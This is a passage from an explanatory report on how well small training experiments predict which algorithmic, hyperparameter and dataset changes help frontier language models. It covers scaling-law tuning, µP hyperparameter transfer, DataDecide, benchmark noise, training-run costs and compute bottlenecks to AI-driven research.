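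The objection is right about the Transformer. In the MIT experiments, the modern Transformer was already nearly eight times as efficient as the LSTM at around 10¹⁵ FLOP. Small runs were enough to see that it was better, though it took larger runs to learn by how much.

Chinchilla's rule is harder to detect in small experiments. Its gain is close to 1 between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, so a direct comparison of two small runs would probably have missed it. Finding it required fitting a curve to many runs that split compute differently between parameters and data. Small experiments could in principle reveal such an improvement, but only as a trend across runs, and Kaplan's team looked for that trend and got it wrong.

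The historical examples also have a selection problem. Large single advances are the easiest to notice, so researchers are likely to find them early and in small tests. Researchers rarely run a large test of an idea that looks harmful in a small model, and nobody can count the good ideas they abandoned for this reason. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that make small models worse and large ones better, but none of the changes they measured is a clear example. The early success of the Transformer therefore does not show that small tests find most of the improvements that work at scale. Larger experiments may also have contributed a good deal to the versions that companies use today. Mixture of experts was already useful in 2022, but the design with a sevenfold gain came from hundreds of further training runs.

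Josephson discusses a related objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that companies can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress has not slowed even though few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that the meaning of "small" has changed, since an experiment on hundreds of current chips is small for a leading company but vast by the standards of a few years ago. He accepts that such mid-sized experiments can probably identify promising compute-dependent ideas without constant tests at the frontier. This is a considerable concession, because the dispute is then about how large a useful experiment has to be, rather than whether developers need full-scale tests.

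### What scale dependence implies for future progress

Forethought reasons that if future improvements are as scale-dependent as past ones, they will become easier to notice as experiments grow, because their value increases with compute. Had nobody invented the Transformer before 2026, even a bad implementation would now beat an LSTM by a factor of perhaps 100, compared with 1,000 for a good one, and would be hard to overlook. Growing budgets may also make new kinds of improvement worthwhile.

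This matters for proposals to slow AI development. Some would cap the compute of the largest training runs, and their supporters worry that better algorithms would steadily weaken the cap. One proposal sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. If much of that decline came from larger training runs, it should slow under a cap, so there would be less need to restrict research as well. Other proposals would let training runs grow while holding back algorithmic research. Forethought expects this to work poorly, because the larger runs would keep making new improvements easier to find.

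The argument for the cap is stronger than the argument that research restrictions would fail. A cap directly prevents developers from getting the additional gains that some improvements give at larger scale. But larger experiments also cost more, so a researcher with a fixed budget can run fewer of them, and it is unclear whether improvements become easier to find overall. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would also leave room for progress, because it is far above the scale at which the Transformer, Chinchilla's rule and mixture of experts all show substantial gains, and it would not stop companies from improving their data.

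Forethought thinks the evidence of scale dependence could raise or lower forecasts of how fast algorithms would improve if compute stopped growing. That rate matters for forecasts of AI systems that automate their own development. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people thought, which suggests that future progress would be slower too. But if each level of compute has its own set of possible improvements, past progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP may be a poor guide to how many remain to be found at 10²⁷.

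Most of this evidence concerns pretraining loss. Forethought thinks it likely that reinforcement learning on checkable problems also helps more at larger scale, since a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes. Khatri's team found a higher ceiling for a larger model, which is consistent with this, but nobody has measured the compute multiplier of reinforcement learning across a range of model sizes. Some improvements to data may help less at larger scale. Forethought cites a study in which filtering out low-quality text helped at small compute budgets, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all.

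## How well carefully run small experiments predict larger ones

Kaplan's team drew the wrong conclusion from a trend across small models. Lourie and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, attribute such failures mainly to poor tuning. They argue that small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters and that researchers rarely search long enough to find good ones. If they are right, a university group could answer many questions about model design using models with a few million parameters. But the Lourie team's own experiments support a more modest claim, that thorough tuning makes small models a good guide to somewhat larger ones, while forecasts for much larger models are mostly noise.

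### Hundreds of settings per model size

The team trained decoder-only Transformers on educational web text. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million to make decisions along the way, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At every size they drew random combinations of seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, from wide ranges. The highest learning rate was 10,000 times the lowest. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest.

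Refitting the law with fewer combinations per model size showed what a less thorough search would have found. With 4 combinations, no scaling law appeared. With 16, the points were still too noisy for a reliable fit. With 64, a curve was clearly visible but predicted larger models poorly. The law was accurate only with 256. Other choices improved the fit but did not determine whether a law appeared. For example, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run cut the squared prediction error by 98 per cent, but a rough law was visible without it. Different ways of counting parameters made little difference.

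Good settings are rarer in small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28 per cent chance of including such a combination at the smaller size and a 73 per cent chance at the larger one. The smaller model needs 16 tries to reach 73 per cent.

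Even 0.1 bits per character is a loose standard. If a token averages four characters, it amounts to about 0.28 in loss per token, while SwiGLU improved the loss by only about 0.05 in the 2021 test. A combination can meet this standard and still have enough error to hide or imitate an improvement several times as large as SwiGLU's.

The team also estimated how many hyperparameters really matter. Near the best combination, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, and only in a few directions. If γ is the number of those directions, the expected gap between the best of M random tries and the true optimum shrinks as

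M^(−2/γ)

Reaching the same gap takes about 14 tries when γ is 1, 100 when it is 2, and 860 when it is 3. These figures ignore noise between seeds. In the experiments, γ fell towards 1 as models grew, so a large model needs fewer tries, though each one takes far more compute.

Ordinary Transformers show that decline on average, but particular designs can depart from it, as HybridNorm did when it collapsed at 3 billion parameters.

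Poor tuning explains only some of the misleading tests in earlier sections. A longer hyperparameter search would have shown that the AdamW baselines were undertuned, but would not have corrected DeepMind's forecast for mixture of experts or revealed the weakness of MiniMax's hybrid.

### Where to place the normalisation layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on whether pre-norm or post-norm works better in Transformers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. The 2017 Transformer used post-norm, which rescales the running total after each update, as HybridNorm does around its feed-forward networks. In 2018, Baevski and Auli switched to pre-norm, which rescales only the input to each update and is now the usual arrangement. Nguyen and Salazar (2019) found pre-norm better in most settings but preferred post-norm for translation with plenty of training data.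 Xiong and colleagues settled the matter in 2020 by showing theoretically that pre-norm gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Pre-norm's advantage is greatest in deep networks, so studying it took a lot of compute.

The new comparison used three sizes. The last column of the table converts the runs into equivalent runs of a billion-parameter model.

| Parameters | Pre-norm runs | Post-norm runs | Cost in 1B runs |
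|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 128 | 511 | 0.01 |
| 34M | 128 | 512 | 0.63 |
| 134M | 128 | 128 | 4.00 |

The main runs used about as much computation as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model, most of it to check the forecast at 134 million parameters. Branching off a phase with a falling learning rate at eight points in each run roughly doubles that total. The random search also varied the architecture, using 2 to 48 layers, so even small models could be deep.

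Post-norm was harder to tune than pre-norm. Even with four times as many tuning attempts at the two smaller sizes, many of its runs clustered at the same higher loss, and this cluster persisted as the models grew. Pre-norm reached a lower loss for the same compute across the tested range. Scaling laws fitted to the two smaller sizes predicted the 134-million-parameter results very well for pre-norm and less well for post-norm.

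Beyond that range, which design is predicted to do better depends on how the team fitted the constant for irreducible loss. With a separate constant for each design, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually did better, but with a shared constant, pre-norm kept a growing lead.

There is a reasonable case for using the same constant for both designs. Both predict the same text, and its inherent unpredictability doesn't depend on the network. If each design could learn anything given enough parameters and data, their losses would approach the same limit. A separately fitted constant also absorbs other errors, such as the imperfect tuning of post-norm. But the shared limit is an assumption about very large models, and the small runs cannot confirm it.

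Forecasts for much larger models would be fragile even if researchers knew the irreducible loss exactly. An appendix derives how an error in one measurement affects a forecast made from a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes. Suppose a researcher measures models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and the reducible loss of the largest is off by 1 per cent. The forecast for 67 million parameters is then also off by 1 per cent, and the forecast for a billion is off by 2.2 per cent. In the invented example at the start of this report, a 2 per cent difference in reducible loss corresponded to a compute multiplier of 1.5.

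The team prefers pre-norm because it was easier to tune, performed better at sizes close to those tested, and keeps its lead if the two designs share a limit. These reasons are sensible, but the team already knew the right answer. A researcher in 2018 with the same results would have had two conflicting forecasts for large models. A harder test would be to apply the method to an open question and publish the forecast before anyone trains the large model.

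The MIT ablations on small models also favoured pre-norm, after trying only a few learning rates. So a small test could identify the better design without hundreds of tuning runs, although pre-norm's advantage may have been exaggerated, since light tuning hurts post-norm more.

The largest model in the study had 268 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Frontier models use tens of millions of times as much training compute.

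### Loss as a stand-in for capability

Anyone who chooses a design by its loss assumes that a lower loss means a more capable model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on the same text and with equal loss perform about equally well on other tasks, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. Lourie and colleagues rely on that result and checked it by plotting loss against accuracy for pre-norm and post-norm models on several multiple-choice tasks that small models can partly answer. The results for both designs fell on the same curve.

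If models with equal loss have equal ability, a developer only has to predict which design reaches a given loss with less compute. The assumption lets the researchers avoid forecasting what a model will be able to do at that loss, which is difficult. Some of them had reported in 2025 that as few as 39 per cent of downstream tasks improve predictably with scale.

Sigmoid attention looks like a counterexample, because in the Tencent experiment its loss was close to the baseline's but its average task score was 16 points lower.

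The suspected mismatch in text length between training and testing could reconcile the two results. If it caused the low score, the model's loss on short texts would also have been high, and the link between loss and ability would still hold.

Loss may also fail to predict task performance for some model designs. Loss is an average over all tokens, so a severe failure on a few of them hardly changes it. If one token in 100 depends on finding a particular earlier word, and the model's loss on those tokens rises by 4, the average rises by only 0.04, but performance on a task made up of such tokens would collapse.

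Changes to the way a network passes information between tokens seem the most likely to make loss a poor guide to task performance. MiniMax's linear hybrid had a favourable loss curve but weak multi-hop reasoning. In the comparison of ten architectures, the Funnel Transformer scored 10 points lower on SuperGLUE than an ordinary Transformer with the same loss. Pre-norm and post-norm models attend to earlier tokens in the same way, so comparing them was an easy test of the assumption that loss predicts task performance.

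Lourie and colleagues recommend checking the link on a few tasks in every new comparison. This check would have exposed the problem with sigmoid attention immediately, but it would probably have missed the weakness of MiniMax's hybrid, which did not appear in small models.

### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

After using a small test to pick a design, the developer still needs hyperparameters for the large model, and searching for them at full size would cost too much. Hyperparameter transfer is a set of rules for converting a small model's settings into a large model's. The best-known version is maximal update parametrization, or µP, which Yang and Hu introduced in 2021.

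A neuron adds up signals from every neuron in the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight. In a network eight times as wide, the sum has eight times as many terms. If an optimizer such as AdamW changes every weight by the same small amount in a consistent direction, the sum changes eight times as much. A learning rate that suited the narrow network can then make the wide one unstable.

µP corrects for this by dividing the learning rate of the large internal matrices by eight. It also starts their weights at smaller values. The table of token vectors keeps its original learning rate, because each token selects a single vector and there is no growing sum. With a rate of 0.004 tuned at a width of 256, a model of width 2,048 would use 0.0005 for its internal matrices and 0.004 for its token table.

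Under this scheme, the best base learning rate should settle at a fixed value as networks get wider, but the theory does not say how soon. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out when transfer is worth using. Suppose that at width n the best loss is still about n^(−α) away from its limit, and the best hyperparameters are about n^(−β) away from theirs. Because the loss is roughly quadratic near the optimum, using the narrow network's settings in a very wide one costs about

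(n^(−β))² = n^(−2β)

As compute budgets grow, transferring hyperparameters from a small model beats tuning the large model directly only if this penalty shrinks faster than the loss gap, which requires β > α/2.

Even under µP, the best learning rate can change with width. In one artificial learning task, the best rate for a two-layer network shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the value that had suited narrower networks was clearly wrong for wider ones. Tests on narrow networks showed no sign of the change.

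The best learning rate has transferred more reliably across widths in language models. When Ghosh and colleagues trained Llama-style Transformers of different widths, most of the fall in loss came from a few directions of weight change that were nearly the same at every width. The remaining directions accounted for the benefit of extra width but had little effect on the best learning rate, which may explain why it usually transfers. The Muon optimizer spread the improvement over many more directions, so its learning rate may transfer less reliably.

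Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Scale Step by Step*, describe a full-scale use of µP with Muon at the South Korean company Kakao. They trained mixture-of-experts models of 0.6 to 30.7 billion parameters, increasing the network's width and number of experts together. The same learning rate was best at all four sizes under µP, whereas the best rate shifted without it. But the candidate rates were spaced up to a factor of three apart, and each model saw only 1.3 billion tokens, so the test could have missed a modest drift. In a closer comparison of a 5.6-billion-parameter model with a 20.7-billion one, on up to 100 billion tokens, the best learning rates were also nearly identical.

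µP handles width better than other kinds of growth. Kim and colleagues kept the number of layers fixed because earlier work had found transfer across depth unstable. The best learning rate also fell as they trained for longer, which µP does not correct. They therefore trained a 10.8-billion-parameter model on about 500 billion tokens at several learning rates, fitted a power law to the best rate, and extended it to 10 trillion tokens. The result was 0.000385.

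The power law fitted well, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect), but this is weaker evidence for the forecast than it seems. The points covered only a doubling of the token count, from 255 to 502 billion, and the forecast extrapolated a further twentyfold. The points were also successive checkpoints of the same few runs, so their errors were probably related.

Kakao used the predicted rate for a model with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. That run took about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as the five proxy runs combined. (The paper gives a factor of 98, which is close to the ratio for one proxy run.) Training was stable, and the model scored higher on MMLU-Pro than two comparable models that had used similar or more compute. This shows that the rate was workable, but a better one may exist. The team acknowledges that it could not search for one at full size.

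Hyperparameter transfer lets a developer use a small model to find suitable settings for a large one, but an improvement can still shrink with scale even when both models are perfectly tuned.

### Choosing between training datasets

Lourie and colleagues limit their method to changes in the model, because loss is not a fair way to compare training data. A model trained on encyclopaedia articles will predict encyclopaedia text better than a model trained on computer code, even if the second model is more useful. Measuring each model on held-out text from its own dataset is also unfair, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. Developers therefore have to compare datasets on downstream tasks, where small models often score close to chance.

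*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured how often experiments on small models identify the better dataset for a larger model. The team, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, prepared 25 training datasets that differed in their sources, deduplication and quality filtering. On each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with 100 tokens per parameter and three random seeds. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours. Most of that went into training the large model on the datasets that developers would have rejected, which they normally can't afford to do.

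The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the dataset that did better in a small model also did better in one with a billion parameters, judged by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better dataset in about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, using roughly 2 per cent of the compute.

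About 60 of the 300 choices were wrong. Some of those errors were probably harmless, because the two datasets were almost equally good. The measure counts such errors the same as choosing the worst dataset over the best, so it doesn't show how much performance a developer would lose. The billion-parameter results are also noisy. For some datasets, scores on most tasks had a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds.

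In principle, fitting a trend to several model sizes should reveal when one dataset will overtake another. The team tried eight ways of doing this, usually by predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. None led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. The measured curves often crossed, but noise made it hard to tell which crossings were real. A fitted trend can anticipate a reversal, but it also magnifies small errors, a trade-off that also affected the comparison of pre-norm and post-norm.

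How well small models predict the results of larger ones depends heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, the easier set of school science questions, researchers could identify the better dataset using small models trained with a hundred-thousandth of the target compute. HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, required far more compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, no model smaller than a partly trained billion-parameter one gave predictions better than chance.

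Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions from small models by scoring them on the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of on accuracy. Accuracy counts the right answer only when it is the model's first choice. If its probability rises from 5 to 20 per cent while a wrong answer stays at 40, accuracy remains zero although the model has improved. On MMLU, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, among others, the probability score correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of the choices with 0.01 per cent of the target compute, about enough to train a model with 10 million parameters. It did not help on two mathematics benchmarks. As the small models approached the target size, accuracy became the better predictor.

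### Signal, noise and the choice of benchmark

*Signal and Noise* explains much of the difference between benchmarks with one ratio. The signal is how far apart a benchmark places different models:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

The noise is how much the score wobbles near the end of a single run:

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints / their average

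Suppose 25 small models score between 30 and 40 on a benchmark, with an average of 35, and each model's score varies by 0.7 from one checkpoint to the next. The signal is 10/35, or 0.29, and the noise is 0.7/35, or 0.02, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about 14. A benchmark with the same spread but twice the variation between checkpoints would have a ratio of about 7, and more of its rankings would be due to chance.

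Measuring noise this way requires no extra training. To check whether it also reflects other sources of randomness, the researchers trained 20 additional billion-parameter models, varying the starting parameters in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between checkpoints also varied more between these runs.

In the DataDecide models, a benchmark's ratio of signal to noise had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the benchmark led to the right choice of dataset, which accounts for about 63 per cent of the variation. Neither signal nor noise alone was closely related to how often the choice was right. The 0.79 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared about 20 measures of spread and chose the one that gave the highest correlation, although many of the others gave similar results. When the researchers predicted the scores of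 a 13-billion-parameter model from smaller ones, the errors were also larger on noisier benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.65.

A developer can improve the ratio without more training. Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints reduces noise, and so does dropping the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Some subsets with fewer than half the questions led to better decisions than the full set. These steps make a small-scale ranking more repeatable, but they cannot correct it if the true order changes with scale.

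### Learning rates that change the ranking

DataDecide set the learning rate by model size, using the same value for every dataset. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) object that developers tune the final model to its data, so a dataset should be judged by the best result it can give. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on a well-known web dataset and on a version with stricter removal of duplicates, repeating the runs with three seeds. The original dataset gave better loss and downstream task results at one ordinary learning rate, but the stricter version was better on both measures at a slightly higher rate.

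Their explanation looks at a single training step. If g is the gradient from the training data, h the gradient from the test text and η the learning rate, the test loss changes by about

−η (h·g) + (η²/2) k

In the first term, h·g measures how well the training data pushes the model towards the test text. In the second, k measures how sharply the loss curves along the step. Suppose dataset A has h·g = 1.0 and k = 4, while dataset B has h·g = 0.9 and k = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss more. At 0.1 the two lower it equally, and at 0.2 B lowers it more, so changing the learning rate alone can reverse the ranking of the datasets.

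Since the first term dominates when η is tiny, Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a learning rate 30 to 300 times lower than usual. When they did this on 23 datasets, the dataset ranking from a 125-million-parameter model correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from billion-parameter models tuned separately for each dataset. They also proved, for a simplified kind of network, that a small enough learning rate preserves the order of the datasets as the network gets wider.

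This supports the view that poor settings cause many of the failures of small tests. The remedy here is a tiny learning rate, which takes much less compute than a long search for the best settings. The main weakness is that the 0.95 refers to loss on one fixed collection of text, the Pile. At a tiny learning rate, the test largely measures how closely each dataset resembles the Pile. That resemblance may well be stable across model sizes without showing which dataset makes a model more capable.

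*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that loss on generic text correlates poorly with downstream performance, and therefore looks for other measurements that could rank DataDecide's 25 datasets using models of 4 to 90 million parameters, without running any downstream tasks. The smallest of these models use about a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute.

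These data studies all stop at about a billion parameters. The largest DataDecide models trained on 100 billion tokens, whereas Kakao's trained on 10 trillion. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a developer who chooses a heavily filtered dataset may have to repeat it many times in a full run. A small run ends before it has to repeat data, so these tests could easily miss the reversal in the benefit of filtering that Forethought cites.

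## What a full test costs and who can run one

The most direct way to test whether a change helps a frontier model is to train two such models, one with the change and one without. This is rarely practical because each model costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Developers instead test ideas at several smaller sizes, then combine many of them in one large model. This is affordable, but they learn much more about how the whole recipe performs than about the effect of any single change.

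### The price of one run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for Epoch AI, convert training compute into dollars with

cost = FLOP / (P × u × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Here P is the peak number of operations a chip can do per second, and u is the fraction of that peak that training achieves. For NVIDIA's H800, P is 9.89 × 10¹⁴. They assume that u is between 0.15 and 0.35 in pretraining and that a GPU-hour costs $1.50 to $3.00. The next table applies these assumptions to Epoch's largest published estimate, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with GPU-hours calculated at u = 0.25.

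| Size of the run | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Price of one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of frontier scale | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5.6 million | $6 million to $28 million |
| 10% of frontier scale | 5 × 10²⁵ | 56 million | $60 million to $280 million |
| Frontier scale | 5 × 10²⁶ | 560 million | $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion |

With the middle values of both ranges, the full-scale run costs about $1.3 billion. A comparison needs at least two runs, or six with three seeds for each version. Even at 1 per cent of frontier scale, six runs would cost $36 million to $170 million. One full-scale run would also take almost eight months on 100,000 H800s.

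These prices are rough. They use an assumed rental price for 2024 and 2025, and newer chips may do more arithmetic per dollar. Training with lower-precision numbers raises the H800's assumed peak speed by about half, which would cut the price by a third if utilisation stayed the same. But the largest runs have probably grown since Epoch's September 2025 estimate.

Small tests cost far less. In the 2026 repeat of the Transformer test, Zhao and colleagues trained each 1.2-billion-parameter model on eight accelerators for about 16 hours, or 128 accelerator-hours. Each 3-billion-parameter model took two machines about three days, or roughly 1,150 accelerator-hours. They don't name the hardware, but at the H800's rental price each smaller run would cost $190 to $380 and each larger run $1,700 to $3,500. Together, the 26 smaller runs and ten completed larger runs would cost about $22,000 to $45,000,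 which many university groups could afford.

Training a 3-billion-parameter model on 23 billion tokens takes about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, slightly less than a millionth of the compute of a frontier-scale run. Training it on all 60 billion tokens in the team's pool of text would take about two millionths.

### A ladder of sizes

Developers save money by testing in stages, as Reflection AI did. They try every idea on a small model, test the successful ones on a larger model, and repeat this until only a few remain.

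A hypothetical example shows how much this saves. Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate changes, of which 20 would help. The first test detects 80 per cent of real improvements (its power) and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the other changes (its false-positive rate). It therefore passes 16 real improvements and 49 useless changes. Only about a quarter of the 65 changes that pass would help, despite the low false-positive rate.

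A second, independent test with the same error rates leaves about 15 candidates, of which 13 are real. If the first test uses a hundred-thousandth of frontier compute, each run costs about $13,000 at the middle price, and testing all 1,000 candidates costs about $13 million. If the second test uses ten times as much compute per run, testing the 65 survivors costs about $8 million. Testing all 1,000 candidates at the larger size would cost about $130 million.

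This calculation assumes that an improvement either works at every size or never works. If 30 of the 980 other changes instead help small models but do nothing for large ones, they pass small tests as often as the real improvements do. The next table shows the expected number of survivors after one, two and three tests, all too small to reveal the problem.

| Effect of the change | Candidates | After one test | After two | After three |
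|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps at every size | 20 | 16 | 13 | 10 |
| Helps only small models | 30 | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| No effect | 950 | 48 | 2 | 0 |
| Share that would help a large model | 2% | 18% | 37% | 40% |

Repeating the test removes nearly all the lucky results, but most of the remaining candidates are still useless in a large model. A fourth small test would only make the developer even more confident that they help small models. Removing them requires at least one stage with a model large enough for their benefit to have visibly shrunk. One increase in model size was enough to expose HybridNorm, which looked good at 1.2 billion parameters and collapsed at 3 billion. MiniMax's hybrid passed a test at 28 billion parameters, and its weakness appeared only later.

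The first test also discards 95 per cent of any ideas that help large models but have no effect on small ones.

### Many changes in one large run

The last step is usually to train a model that the developer intends to release. It includes all the surviving changes, because a separate large run for each would cost too much. If the model turns out well, the developer knows that the combination works, but not whether each change does.

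Suppose a developer combines ten changes that each had a compute multiplier of 1.1 in smaller tests. If the gains multiply, the combination should have a multiplier of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The large run achieves 2.0. Several explanations fit this result about equally well:

- All ten multipliers shrank to about 1.07.
- Seven changes kept their full benefit and three did nothing.
- Nine kept their full benefit and the tenth did harm, with a multiplier of 0.85.

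In the third case, removing one change would improve the next model by 18 per cent, but the developer can't tell from the result which change it is. The developer could repeat the run ten times, leaving out a different change each time. At a tenth of frontier scale, those ten runs would cost $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion in total. Khatri's team did this for its reinforcement-learning recipe in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $24,000 to $48,000 each at the same rental prices.

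Even the figure of 2.0 would be uncertain, because the developer normally has no large model trained with the old recipe and estimates how well one would have done from a scaling law fitted to smaller runs. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.05), a 1 per cent error in forecasting it changes the estimated multiplier by about 22 per cent.

A company can accept this ignorance if all it wants is a good model. It matters more when the company reuses the recipe for its next model, or when others copy the recipe and assume each part has been proven. A small example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model, originally one with 124 million parameters, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Each record builds on the code of the previous one. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that an AI system found that the compiled code had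 been ignoring a setting called window_size. Human contributors had missed this for months. They had no reason to check whether the setting did anything, because the whole program got faster with each new record.

### The share of compute that goes to experiments

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute went into the final training runs of released models. They took spending for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai from stock-market filings and used Epoch's earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column is the product of the first two figures.

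| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

All three companies therefore spent most of this money on something other than final runs. This is consistent with testing being expensive, but the money also paid for generating synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the money, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

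The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimate cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12 per cent. That is probably too low, because Denain and Wu could not remove the Hailuo experiments from the total.

It is unclear whether companies behind the frontier can skip most experiments by copying proven methods. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. In a separate article, Epoch AI notes that both companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the cost of finding out what works. This makes sense if improvements depend on a developer's own code, data and model size, because a company that copies a change would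 still have to check that it works in its own setting.

MiniMax's entire R&D compute budget for the year would have paid for about one run at a tenth of frontier scale, but not for a baseline run to compare it with. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Two full-scale runs, one of them the baseline, would take more than 60 per cent of that. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the two runs would take about 5 per cent of it. However, much of that compute has to serve customers, and OpenAI could use the compute for the baseline run to train a better model instead.

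The richest developers can therefore afford an occasional full test, but they have a strong reason not to run one. For everyone else, the main obstacle is gathering enough compute to work on one problem for months, rather than a worldwide shortage of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest is spread among many owners.

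### Who publishes large comparisons

Outside the richest companies, most large published comparisons come from developers that release their models' parameters. The next table gives estimated costs for some of the comparisons described above, using the middle values of Denain and Wu's assumptions. Each cost covers one model with the change and one without.

| Comparison | Compute per run (FLOP) | Times smaller than frontier scale | Price of two runs |
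|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute for AI: training datasets, 1B model | 6 × 10²⁰ | 830,000 | $3,000 |
| Stanford optimizer team: Hyperball, 8B model | 8 × 10²¹ | 66,000 | $39,000 |
| Moonshot: Kimi Linear, 48B model (3B active) | 2.5 × 10²² | 20,000 | $130,000 |
| MiniMax: sparse attention, 109B model (6B active) | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4,500 | $550,000 |

Developers also publish reports on much larger models, such as Kakao's, but without a matching baseline.

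The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes smaller comparisons but includes the options that failed. The chip time for its DataDecide project would cost $1.2 million to $2.5 million at the same prices. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, documents its training experiments in public while they are under way, so its failures are visible too. A company reporting on a new product has less reason to describe the changes it dropped, so its published comparisons probably overstate how often improvements survive.

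### Whether more researchers can replace experiments

If large tests limit progress, hiring more researchers will help only so much, and so will AI systems that do researchers' work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for AI research. They assume that research effort is

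F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where K is research compute, L is researchers' labour and γ sets their relative importance. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress, and at 0 extra researchers contribute nothing without extra compute.

A company that minimises its costs will shift towards compute when researchers become more expensive relative to chips. The size of the shift reveals σ:

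ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The result was σ = 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher. On this estimate, researchers and compute replace each other easily.

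They then assumed that what matters is the number of experiments near frontier scale rather than the amount of compute. If T is the compute used for training models, that number is

E = xK/T

where x allows for smaller experiments. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from a thousandth of frontier scale, x is 1,000. As models grow, T rises and the same research compute buys fewer useful experiments. With this definition the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so additional researchers would be almost worthless without more near-frontier experiments.

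The contrast between the two results shows how much depends on whether small tests are informative, but neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the estimate reflects how headcount moved with wages and chip prices. They acknowledge this estimate could be badly wrong and don't claim to know which version of the model is right.

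The value of x doesn't affect the estimate as long as it stays constant. Tom Davidson, who also wrote about this question in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), thinks x may rise because researchers might learn to extrapolate from ever smaller fractions of frontier scale. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a developer that doubles its algorithmic efficiency can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability.

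Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments became considerably scarcer over the previous ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, and that this scarcity did not slow algorithmic progress. Josephson also discusses this argument.

This is good evidence that researchers don't need to test every idea near the frontier, but weaker evidence that the shortage has had no effect. The MIT study found that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from using the Transformer with larger budgets, which raises efficiency even without new ideas. The historical trend could therefore hide a slowdown in discovery.

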